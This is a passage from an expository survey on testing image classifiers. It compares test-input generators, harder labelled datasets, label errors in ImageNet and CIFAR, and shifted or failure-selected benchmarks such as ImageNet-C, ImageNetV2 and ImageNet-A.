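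Riccio and Tonella compared the same kind of check with human judgments, and their results cast doubt on the 42 percent figure. Human judges agreed on 99 of DLFuzz's 100 altered MNIST digits and found all 99 valid, but the program from Dola and colleagues rejected 59 of them. That program did worse on DeepXplore's digits, rejecting 65 of the 75 that people could read and accepting all 18 that they could not. A second program, SelfOracle, accepted all of DLFuzz's digits but did almost as badly on DeepXplore's.

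Across all three datasets, the two programs' results matched people's judgments about 78 percent of the time. Many of the mistakes occurred because every MNIST digit has a black background, so an autoencoder trained on MNIST reproduces grey backgrounds badly. The programs therefore rejected images with grey backgrounds even when the digits were clear. They also wrongly accepted some photographs. Both accepted all 20 of SINVAD's ImageNet images, including four that people agreed showed no real object, because the autoencoders had learned to reproduce almost any texture.

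Neither program checks the label. Both accepted every house number SINVAD made, though people confirmed only about six of the 100 as failures. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), recent studies use both automated and manual checks. A program can filter out some unusable images before people see them, but at these error rates it would also discard many real failures. Someone still has to confirm what each remaining image shows.

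### Why rankings of generators change between datasets

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, ran AdvGAN, DeepHunter, DeepFault and SINVAD on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets. AdvGAN trains a network to produce, in one pass, a change to any image that is meant to make the classifier get it wrong. DeepHunter tries many changes, such as shifts in brightness or position, and favors those that activate new parts of the classifier. DeepFault finds the units most strongly linked to past errors and changes pixels to activate them. The table gives the percentage of starting images for which each tool found at least one misclassified version.

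| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 99.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| SINVAD | 89.0 | 52.3 | 100.0 |
| DeepHunter | 71.4 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| DeepFault | 1.0 | 90.0 | 42.6 |

SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is meaningless because its autoencoder couldn't handle large photographs and produced invalid images, some of them plain black, which the classifier did not assign to the original class. The other three rank in exactly the opposite order on ImageNet and MNIST. A researcher who had tested only on MNIST would have chosen AdvGAN and dropped DeepFault, which did best on both sets of photographs.

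Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that DeepFault's result on MNIST was only 1 percent because its strategy doesn't suit such simple images. By their figures, it also hardly changed the digits. Its average change was about a thirtieth the size of AdvGAN's and a sixtieth the size of its changes on CIFAR-10. It might have done much better if it had been allowed to make larger changes. DeepFault also learns from a classifier's past errors, and an accurate MNIST classifier makes few.

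The ranking also depends on what the researchers count. DeepHunter found a misclassified version for 72 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs, but it tried so many changes that the classifier misread only 6 percent of the images it generated. The figures for SINVAD were 52 and 80 percent. DeepHunter therefore looks better for finding weaknesses near as many photographs as possible, and SINVAD looks better if each generated image takes a lot of work to check.

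Nobody checked whether these images still match their labels, so all the percentages are upper limits. Riccio and Tonella's judges confirmed 56 of 100 misclassified digits from SINVAD as real errors. If the same share applied here, SINVAD's 89 percent on MNIST would fall to about 50. The study used a program to measure how natural the images look by comparing them with the originals, but this doesn't detect whether a 4 has turned into a 9.

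Rankings also changed with the dataset in the other two comparisons, even after people had checked the images. DeepJanus came second of five on MNIST and last on SVHN. In the study by Maryam and colleagues, with large steps, the GAN produced the most confirmed failures on MNIST and the diffusion model the fewest, but on CIFAR-10 the diffusion model produced seven times as many as the GAN. A tool's rank on MNIST is therefore poor evidence of its rank elsewhere. Each dataset came with a different classifier, however, so these results don't show that the images alone change the order.

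### Searching for confident mistakes

The searches described so far tend to find images that leave the classifier undecided between two classes. Confident mistakes are often more worrying, because a bank that sends only low-confidence digits to a clerk would miss them. *BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for searching for images on which a classifier has a chosen level of confidence.

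The method draws codes from a generative model and favors those that are both typical of the data and close to the chosen confidence. For a single class, the probability of drawing a code $z$ is

$$p(z \mid t) \propto p(z)\,\exp\left(-\frac{(f(g(z)) - t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $p(z)$ is how common the code $z$ is, $g(z)$ is the image it decodes into, $f$ is the classifier's confidence in the chosen class, and $t$ is the target confidence. Booth and colleagues fixed $\sigma$, which controls how closely $f$ must match $t$, at 0.05. Without $p(z)$, the method could return strange images that nobody would ever encounter.

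To find confident mistakes, Booth and colleagues trained a GAN on all the digits but one, then looked for generated images that the classifier was almost certain showed the missing digit. Since the GAN had never seen that digit, anything it drew should have been a different one. The results included thin eights classified as ones, and sixes and nines classified as fours. This method doesn't require tracking a starting label, but the correct label for an image can still be unclear. They remark that a person might make some of the same mistakes, and a very thin 8 may no longer be clearly an 8.

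Booth and colleagues also looked for confident mistakes in the ordinary test sets. Their MNIST classifier made 84 errors with a confidence of at least 0.85. After relabeling the images, they attributed 60 of the errors to wrong labels, which left 24 real failures. That count of wrong labels is probably too high, since Northcutt and colleagues checked the same kind of confident disagreement in their audit and found only 15. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier made 802 confident errors, and 51 of the 93 that Booth and colleagues inspected were real failures.

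The classifier was also rarely undecided, splitting its confidence roughly evenly between two classes on only 12 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, compared with 162 on Fashion-MNIST. Those 12 images covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, while the generator produced examples for 38. The generated images therefore let a person see how the classifier separates pairs of digits for which the test set has no undecided examples.

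The method can also be informative for classifiers trained on a different dataset. Booth and colleagues compared two classifiers trained to read house numbers, one of which had also been adapted to MNIST using unlabeled digits. The adaptation raised accuracy on MNIST from 61 to 71 percent. They then tested each classifier on 100 generated digits that it had classified with high confidence, which were labeled by hand. The adapted classifier was right on 72 percent of its digits, compared with 80 percent for the other. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the adapted classifier may be overconfident, which its overall accuracy would not reveal.

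### Generators in 2026

Recent work pays more attention to whether people accept the results. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested a simple way to make a GAN's images more realistic, which is to pull each code toward the average code:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

With $\psi = 1$ the code is unchanged, and with $\psi = 0.5$ it moves halfway to the average $\bar{w}$. Lower values of $\psi$ make the images more typical but less varied.

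For each setting, two assessors judged whether each of 25 misclassified images was a valid example of its original class. Without the adjustment, they accepted 11 of 25 on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 23 on Fashion-MNIST. At $\psi = 0.6$, the MNIST count rose to 20. Another version lowered $\psi$ only as far as each code required. The assessors accepted just 15 of its digits, but it needed only about 11 starting codes per accepted image, compared with about 46 without adjustment.

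Fashion-MNIST shares MNIST's format, so low resolution can't explain why people rejected more than half of the unadjusted digits. A small change to a stroke can turn one digit into another, while a shirt with slightly different sleeves is usually still a shirt. With 25 images per setting, though, only large differences are informative. The question may also have encouraged acceptance, because the assessors knew the intended class. Someone told that an ambiguous digit is meant to be a 4 may agree more readily than someone who has to choose among all ten digits.

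In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) describe earlier generative methods as typically limited to simple datasets, and they test their own on ImageNet, portraits and street scenes. Their method first generates an image from noise with a diffusion model. It then trains a small added network, for that one image, to push the classifier toward a chosen wrong answer while keeping the image close to the first version. This training takes 2,500 steps per image.

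Weissl and colleagues report 20 to 100 percent more relevant failures than earlier generators in a similar running time, and people rated the images as up to 90 percent more realistic. Their human study also lets people say they are unsure whether the original label still applies and counts those answers separately, so an ambiguous photograph doesn't have to be classed as either a failure or an invalid image. This option would have been just as useful for the disputed digits on MNIST.

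## Harder labelled datasets used in place of MNIST

A researcher who needs more failures can also switch to a dataset on which well-trained classifiers still make many errors. LeNet-5 misclassifies about 0.8 percent of MNIST's test digits, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an error rate of nearly 10 percent for a LeNet on Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures. The researcher doesn't have to weaken the classifier to get these errors, but many of them aren't failures, because people often can't agree on the correct label in several of the harder datasets.

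### Datasets in MNIST's format

Four replacements use small grey images like MNIST's, so code written for MNIST runs on them with little or no change. The best known is Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures from the catalogue of the clothing retailer Zalando. Its ten classes are T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced the dataset and tested the same simple classifiers on it and on MNIST. Newer networks have lower error rates on Fashion-MNIST than LeNet, but much higher ones than they have on digits. The best of eight networks compared in *Residual Feature-Reutilization Inception Network for Image Classification* (2024) got 3.8 percent of the Fashion-MNIST images wrong.

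Kuzushiji-MNIST has 70,000 images of ten characters in the cursive script of old Japanese books. It is harder than MNIST because writers drew the same character in quite different ways. Most people can't read the script, even in Japan, so a researcher would need trained readers to confirm a failure.

EMNIST adds letters to the digits. Its "Balanced" version has 131,600 images in 47 classes, some of which merge the capital and small forms of a letter. It still has separate classes for the digit 0 and the letter O, and for 1 and I. Nobody can reliably tell these apart without a surrounding word, so many EMNIST errors are probably not classifier failures.

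*Overhead MNIST* (Noever and Miller Noever, 2021) introduces a dataset of satellite images shrunk to MNIST's format, showing ten kinds of object, including ships, stadiums and car parks. A network trained on the dataset got about 3.6 percent wrong, 18 times the error rate of a strong MNIST ensemble. But the dataset has only 9,584 images, and by the test counts in the paper, the network made fewer than 50 errors.

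### House numbers and photographs

SVHN has about 600,000 color images of digits from house numbers, each 32 pixels square, in the same ten classes as MNIST. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color photographs of the same size, showing four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs in 100 narrower classes, so a classifier has a tenth as many examples of each class.

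The standard version of ImageNet is much larger, with over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, including more than 100 breeds of dog. The official test set's labels are secret, so researchers test on the 50,000 validation images instead.

| Dataset | Test images | Classes | Main difficulty | Lowest published error, % (year) | Known label errors, % | Genuine failures left (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
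| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 10 | Similar garments | 3.1 (2020) | – | 170 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 10,000 | 10 | Varied forms of each character | About 1 (2020) | – | Up to 100 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 18,800 | 47 | Letters that look like digits | About 9 (2020) | – | Up to 1,700 |
| Overhead MNIST | About 1,300 | 10 | Tiny satellite images | 3.6 (2021) | – | Up to 50 |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 10 | Blur and neighboring digits | 1.1 (2019) | – | Up to 290 |
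| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 10 | Varied photographs | 0.5 (2021) | 0.54 | 0 to 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 100 | Narrow classes, few examples | 4.0 (2023) | 5.85 | 0 to 400 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 1,000 | Similar classes, several objects | 9.0 (2022) | 5.83 | 1,000 to 4,000 |

The label-error rates come from the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, which did not cover the first five datasets. For the two CIFAR sets, the lower estimate in the last column subtracts the label errors from the classifier's errors, and the higher one counts every error as a failure. The Fashion-MNIST figure uses the share of confident errors that Booth and colleagues judged to be real failures (51 of 93). All of these estimates could be far off.

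Several of the lowest error rates come from websites that collect published results, which are less reliable than the papers. Wizwand is the source for SVHN. It lists two different best accuracies for Fashion-MNIST, 96.91 percent on its *fashion mnist* page and 97.9 percent on its *image classification* page, which is also the source for CIFAR-100. Many of the records are old but still stand. In April 2026, the top accuracy on Codesota's *CIFAR-10* page was still 99.5 percent.

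Researchers can find more failures by using a more ordinary classifier than the record holder. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) used a network with 86.64 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, which means about 1,340 errors. Even if all 585 estimated label errors were among them, about 750 failures would remain. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned networks in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reach about 98 percent accuracy, which leaves about 150 failures by the same calculation.

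### Clothes that people cannot tell apart

Much of the error on Fashion-MNIST comes from a few garments that look alike in such small images. The network in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) often mistook shirts for T-shirts, coats, pullovers or dresses. Most of the suspect training labels listed in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) are for the same garments.

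People also struggle to classify Fashion-MNIST pictures. Noever and Miller Noever asked a volunteer with fashion experience to sort 1,270 of them, twice. The volunteer agreed with the recorded label 85 percent of the time in both rounds, slightly more often than untrained workers had in an earlier test (83.5 percent). Shirts, T-shirts and coats accounted for 178 of the 191 errors in the first round and 162 of the 189 in the second. Between rounds, accuracy on T-shirts rose from 75 to 96 percent, while accuracy on shirts fell from 58 to 34 percent. The volunteer had apparently changed how they told the two apart rather than become better at it. Networks match the labels more often than people do, probably because they have learned some of the catalogue's labelling conventions.

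Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimated how much error people's disagreement over labels makes unavoidable. They collected several people's labels for each Fashion-MNIST test image and reduced the task to two classes: shirts, T-shirts, pullovers, coats and dresses in one, everything else in the other. The lowest error any classifier can expect is then

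$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(c_i,\, 1-c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the share of people who put image $i$ in the first class and $n$ is the number of images. If nine people in ten choose the first class, even the best possible answer will disagree with a randomly chosen person one time in ten.

On a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST, the estimated unavoidable error was 3.48 percent. Ishida and colleagues scored an ordinary network, ResNet-18, against randomly drawn human labels and found an error of 3.85 percent. The estimate implies that about nine-tenths of the network's error was unavoidable, even though the two-class task does not count confusing a shirt with a coat as an error.

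This doesn't mean that nine-tenths of the errors on the standard test are unavoidable, because the standard labels come from the catalogue, and people looking at a thumbnail may be less certain than someone with the full photograph. Ishida and colleagues saw this effect on CIFAR-10, where a network scored on the original labels made fewer errors than the supposed minimum. A team using Fashion-MNIST could report failures among the five similar garments separately, or have several people check each failure.

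### Photographs with several correct labels

ImageNet's labels can leave out objects that appear in a photograph because workers saw only one proposed name and just had to confirm that the object was there, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. One photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. A classifier that outputs "desk" for it gets no credit. Some classes also overlap completely, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer".

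Several groups have relabeled the ImageNet validation images. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected candidate labels from a group of classifiers, about seven per image, and asked people to accept or reject each one. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators draw a box around every object that people notice at first sight. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, twice the rate in the table. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8 percent showed none of the 1,000. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reported an earlier stage of this work, covering 625 classes, in which those two shares were about 40 and 5 percent.

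The relabelers also disagree with one another. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier efforts and found that several studies had reviewed 57 percent of the validation images, but only 33 percent of the whole set had received the same labels from every study that reviewed them. Some classes need an expert to label them correctly. When an expert checked four classes from the weasel family, only 2 percent of the "black-footed ferret" labels were right, and most of the animals with that label were pet ferrets.

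### What remains after relabeling

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed review of ImageNet errors. The network it examined had an error rate of 10.5 percent when scored against ImageNet's one label per image. On a subset of about 20,000 images for which earlier researchers had recorded every acceptable label they could find, its error rate was 3.7 percent, or 676 apparent mistakes.

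A panel of five then examined all 676 apparent mistakes and found that 298 were correct, unclear or due to a bad label. That left 378 mistakes, an error rate of about 2 percent. This is roughly four-fifths lower than the original 10.5 percent, mostly because the classifier had named something acceptable, though the comparison is approximate because the original figure covers all 50,000 images. A second network's count fell from 341 apparent mistakes to 249.

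The panel called 155 of the first network's 378 mistakes "major", meaning obviously wrong to someone who knows the classes. In one, the network mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. In most of the other mistakes, it confused similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog. No pair of classes accounted for more than five mistakes, so grouping them by class alone would have done little to reveal common causes.

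The new labels from Volkov and colleagues give less favorable results. EVA-02, the most accurate network they tested, had an error rate of 8.67 percent on the original labels and 8.62 percent on the new ones, leaving out images with no valid class. But the errors fall on different images. The table gives counts calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

| Images | Number | EVA-02's errors on the new labels |
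|---|---|---|
| Original label right, one class present | 28,685 | 890 |
| Original label right, several classes present | 15,279 | 510 |
| Original label wrong | 4,150 | 2,750 |

EVA-02 made about 4,170 errors on the original labels. If its predictions had differed from every wrong label, it would have made at least 5,540, so it must have matched the wrong label on at least 1,370 images. A failure search that relies on the original labels would miss all of these errors.

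Whether these errors are failures depends on how clear the new labels are. Volkov and colleagues corrected one snake's label only after tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah, and few people could have agreed on the species by looking at it. The estimate of 1,000 to 4,000 failures reflects this doubt. The low end comes from scaling the 378 mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues confirmed up to the full 50,000 images, and the high end includes all of EVA-02's errors on the new labels. The panel may also have been more lenient because its members judged whether a given answer was acceptable instead of labeling each image from scratch.

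Models that did not train on ImageNet's labels gain more from the corrections. GPT-5.4's error rate fell from 27.5 to 22.4 percent. It still misclassified about 5,500 images that show one class and had the right label all along, or 19 percent of such images.

### Images that every classifier gets wrong

An obvious way to find hard images is to keep those that many classifiers get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested this on ImageNet with the labels from Volkov and colleagues. All 66 classifiers in one group got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of all images. Only 11 percent were correctly labeled pictures of a single class that no classifier named.

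The share of wrong labels among the images a search keeps is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, $c$ the share of mislabeled images that the search keeps, and $f$ the share of all images that it keeps. Here $\pi$ is 11.1 percent, $f$ is 3.8 percent and $\theta$ is 61 percent, so $c$ is about 21 percent. The search kept about one in five mislabeled images but fewer than one in 50 correctly labeled ones. Good classifiers can learn to recognize an unusual picture of a dog, but they will keep "failing" on a dog labeled as a cat unless they learn the mistake.

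Each time Guo made the search stricter by halving the number of images kept, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Guo found that relabeling partly solves this problem. Of the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified, two independent relabelings agreed that 444 showed only the labeled class, which makes the labels of those 444 much more trustworthy. The images are also still hard, since other classifiers got only 44 percent of them right.

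### Replacements that are nearly saturated

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to its ceiling. The best classifier makes about 50 errors, and the test set has an estimated 54 wrong labels. Guo compared each label with the most common vote among about 50 people and counted about 80 wrong labels. Some of Guo's strictest searches kept only 13 images, 7 of which were mislabeled. CIFAR-10 is still useful for testing an ordinary network, but testing one of the strongest classifiers on it would run into nearly the same problem as on MNIST.

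The best CIFAR-100 classifiers also make fewer errors than the estimated number of wrong labels, so they must reproduce some of those labels. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, the best classifiers make perhaps 100 errors. The error rate on SVHN is almost as low, but its test set is larger, so the best classifiers make nearly three times as many errors. Error rates are higher on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet, but the records in the table are four to six years old, and doubtful labels make small improvements hard to interpret.

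### The cost of moving up

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, a CIFAR image has 3,072, and an ImageNet photograph at the usual input size has about 150,000. ImageNet also has about 20 times as many training images as MNIST, so one pass through them involves roughly 4,000 times as much data. Researchers can avoid most of the training computation by downloading trained classifiers, as Guo did with 103 of them, but a search that generates or alters images still has to run the classifiers many times.

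Human checking is slower and takes more skill on harder datasets. Almost anyone can judge a digit in a few seconds. The ImageNet panel had to discuss every image its members disagreed on, and once searched for pictures of a city's taxis to decide whether a yellow car was a taxi. AI judges are only a partial substitute. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check random ImageNet labels and counted a label as wrong when both models rejected it. This method found 47 percent of the wrong labels, and about a third of the labels both models rejected were correct.

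Generated images are also less dependable on harder datasets. The autoencoder that Maryam and colleagues tested needed about three times as many human checks per confirmed failure on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. Their diffusion model did better on CIFAR-10, so a team that changes datasets may have to change generators too.

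## Test sets of shifted and deliberately hard photographs

Accuracy on ImageNet's own test images, like MNIST's test error, applies only to similar pictures. Since 2019, researchers have built several test sets that keep many of ImageNet's classes but change the pictures. All the sets expose failures, but some are much less useful than others for estimating how often a network would fail in ordinary use.

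### Corrupted copies of ordinary photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which alters ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Each corruption comes in five strengths, so every photograph has 75 altered copies. MNIST-C is based on ImageNet-C.

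Some corruptions do far more damage than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$. The final score is the average over the 15 corruptions, times 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

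ResNet-50, then a widely used network, scored 76.7. Its error rate on ordinary photographs was 23.9 percent, compared with AlexNet's 43.5 percent, so it cut errors by almost half on ordinary photographs but by only about a quarter on corrupted ones. Years of progress had made networks more accurate but not much more robust to corruption. ResNet-50's relative corruption error, a measure that Mu and Gilmer also report for MNIST-C, was 105, which means it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did.

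Newer models do better, but corruption still lowers their accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a large model of the same name, trained without labels, did better on ImageNet-C than the leading models it was compared with. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), a blur like frosted glass lowered the zero-shot accuracy of a large version of CLIP on ImageNet by 9.4 percent.

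Classifiers make a huge number of errors on ImageNet-C, but not all of them are failures. All 75 altered copies of a photograph keep the original's label, so one wrong label can produce 75 apparent errors. The strongest corruptions may also leave too little of the object for people to recognize. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the set also leaves out some common changes, including hiding part of the object, rotating it or moving it within the frame. Moving the object probably matters less here than in MNIST-C, since objects in photographs already vary much more in position than MNIST's digits do.

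### New photographs collected by the original recipe

ImageNetV2 tests networks on new photographs that nobody has tried to make difficult. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs only from Flickr, which ImageNet had also used, and from a similar period. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 48 candidates at a time and selected those that showed a named class. The researchers then chose ten photographs for each of the 1,000 classes and removed any with wrong labels.

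Every network did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the expected error rates on the distributions those sets were drawn from. The gap between $L_S$ and $L_D$ measures how far researchers have tuned networks to the old test images, the gap between $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ measures how much the two kinds of image differ, and the gap between $L_{D'}$ and $L_{S'}$ measures the effect of chance in sampling the new images. With 10,000 images, chance should rarely change the error rate by more than 1 percentage point, so it can't explain the drop in accuracy.

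Tuning is also an unlikely explanation. If it were the cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, because their designers had the most previous results to learn from. In fact, the order of the networks hardly changed, and better networks lost slightly less:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

By this formula, a network with 70 percent accuracy on the old images should get 57.5 percent on the new ones, and one with 80 percent should get 68.6 percent. Yadav and Bottou found that classifiers also kept much the same ranking on MNIST's lost digits.

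The remaining possibility is the images themselves. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test set, which differed in how many workers had to select a photograph for it to be included.

| Version | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 70 percent of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 |
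| The ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three versions contain correctly labeled photographs from the same pool, but average accuracy varies by 14 points. A researcher could make the same classifier look much better or worse just by changing how clearly each photograph has to show its class.

The 11.8-point drop probably overstates the difference between the original images and their closest match. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the share who selected it is a noisy measure of its clarity. Engstrom and colleagues later estimated that correcting for the bias from this noise would reduce the drop to less than 3.6 points.

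Recht and colleagues also repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 new photographs. The best network's error rate rose from 1.6 to 4.5 percent. People did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, even on the images that were hardest for the networks. Many of the extra errors are therefore probably real failures. But the new set is small, so an error rate of 4.5 percent amounts to only 90 errors.

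### Changes of style, position and place

ImageNet-R has 30,000 pictures that show things from 200 of ImageNet's classes as paintings, cartoons, toys, origami and other forms instead of ordinary photographs. When it came out in 2020, ResNet-50 got about 64 percent of the pictures wrong, compared with 8 percent of ordinary photographs from the same classes. Most people can recognize a cartoon dog, so many of these errors count as failures, but they matter only if the classifier will have to handle pictures like these.

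According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), ObjectNet's makers collected its images through crowdsourcing and controlled the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. A chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom, for example. In the original 2019 study, networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Nobody chose the photographs by whether a network got them wrong, so a network's error rate on ObjectNet is a usable measure of how often it fails on that mix of positions and rooms. The mix is artificial, though, since most chairs in real photographs are upright.

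WILDS, a collection of ten datasets released in 2021, uses shifts that occur when models are deployed. One dataset contains tissue slides from several hospitals. A network trained on slides from some of them was about 93 percent accurate on new slides from the same hospitals but only about 70 percent accurate on slides from another hospital. Another dataset has test photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in new locations. These results are easier to apply to real use than those from ImageNet-C, because a hospital that buys such a classifier faces the same shift. For the team with the cheque reader, the equivalent would be training on cheques from some branches and testing on cheques from others.

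### Photographs chosen because a network got them wrong

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that were hard for ResNet-50. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built it as follows:

1. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, so that mistaking one for another would be a serious error.
2. They downloaded labeled photographs of these classes from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and a search engine.
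3. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence.
4. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as Persian cats classified as lynxes.
5. Graduate students who had memorized the classes then picked clear photographs that showed only one class.

The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students kept 80. The full set has 7,500 photographs.

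A newly trained ResNet-50 was only 2.17 percent accurate on these images, while ordinary networks are at least 90 percent accurate on ImageNet's usual photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students were about 90 percent accurate, so most of the network's errors are failures on photographs that people can classify. Up to 750 of the photographs may be hard even for people who have studied the classes.

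The table compares the first published results with those *DINOv3* lists for ViT-22B, a very large network from 2023. ViT-22B was 89.5 percent accurate on ImageNet's ordinary validation images.

| Test set | What changes | Early result | ViT-22B's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same recipe | 72.2% for the best network | 83.2 |
| ImageNet-R | Style | About 36% for ResNet-50 | 94.3 |
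| ObjectNet | Position, viewpoint and background | 40 to 45 points below ImageNet | 74.3 |
| ImageNet-A | Chosen because ResNet-50 failed | 2.2% for ResNet-50 | 83.8 |

By 2025, the strongest models trained on images with captions had passed ViT-22B on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and DINOv3 was close behind the best of them. Descriptions of ImageNet-A as nearly impossible are therefore out of date. The gap on ImageNetV2 has narrowed too, as ViT-22B scored higher than the roughly 79 percent that the formula from Recht and colleagues would have predicted. Scores for different test sets are not directly comparable, because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have only 200 classes to confuse.

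### How selection by failure distorts the results

The two networks that chose the images for ImageNet-A would score exactly zero on it, however good they were. A different network gets a score that depends partly on how many errors it shares with them. If network A chose the images, then network B's accuracy on them is

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{A and B both wrong})}{P(\text{A wrong})}$$

Suppose that networks A and B each get 20 percent of ordinary photographs wrong, and that half of these errors are on the same images. On the images A got wrong, A's accuracy is 0 percent and B's is 50 percent. If they shared no errors, B's would be 100 percent. Since the networks are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, B leads only because A was used to select the images.

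It's hard to tell how much this effect has distorted published comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a small vision transformer, which is built differently from ResNet-50, was 19.0 percent accurate, while a modified ResNet of about the same size was 14.6 percent accurate. The transformer may have scored higher partly because it resembles ResNet-50 less. But differing from ResNet-50 is clearly not enough for a high score, since AlexNet scored only 1.77 percent. The later gains are unlikely to come mainly from this effect, because the same newer models also improved on ObjectNet, whose makers did not select images for being misclassified.

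ImageNet-A also doesn't measure how often a network fails in ordinary use. A network that misclassifies 98 percent of the dragonflies in ImageNet-A might misclassify only a small share of the original 81,413 photographs. The 8,925 that passed the filter don't give a failure rate either, because a photograph could pass only if every crop was misclassified, and some of the website labels may have been wrong. Guo's relabeling results for ImageNet showed how quickly wrong labels build up among images that many networks "fail" on, which is why the students' months of checking were important.

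The same kind of selection affects language benchmarks. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) describes how the makers of that exam, a set of expert-level questions, rejected any question that leading models could answer. When they released it in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and OpenAI's o1 8 percent. This selection almost guaranteed low scores, so they show little about how often these models fail on expert questions in general.

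### Why researchers use selected failures anyway

Collecting photographs that classifiers get wrong takes work, but other researchers can then use them with little effort. A ResNet-50 with 2.17 percent accuracy on ImageNet-A makes about 7,300 errors on its 7,500 photographs. ImageNet's validation set has 10,000 ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, and a network with 90 percent accuracy on them makes about 1,000 errors. A team that downloads ImageNet-A can have several thousand failures to study the same day, most with labels that people have carefully checked.

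The examples can also suggest why classifiers fail. After looking at tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that networks often confuse an object with its usual surroundings. For example, they classify hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds and associate snow with shovels. Across different frames of a swimming alligator, a classifier's answer changed among cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. A researcher could test one of these ideas by checking how often a network classifies an empty feeder as a bird in ordinary photographs.

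These failures also help researchers check whether a fix works. Training on images with altered textures greatly improves results on artificially corrupted photographs, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Training ResNet-50 on 80 percent of ImageNet-A gave no clear improvement on the other 20 percent, which suggests that the failures don't share one simple cause that training on a few thousand examples could correct.

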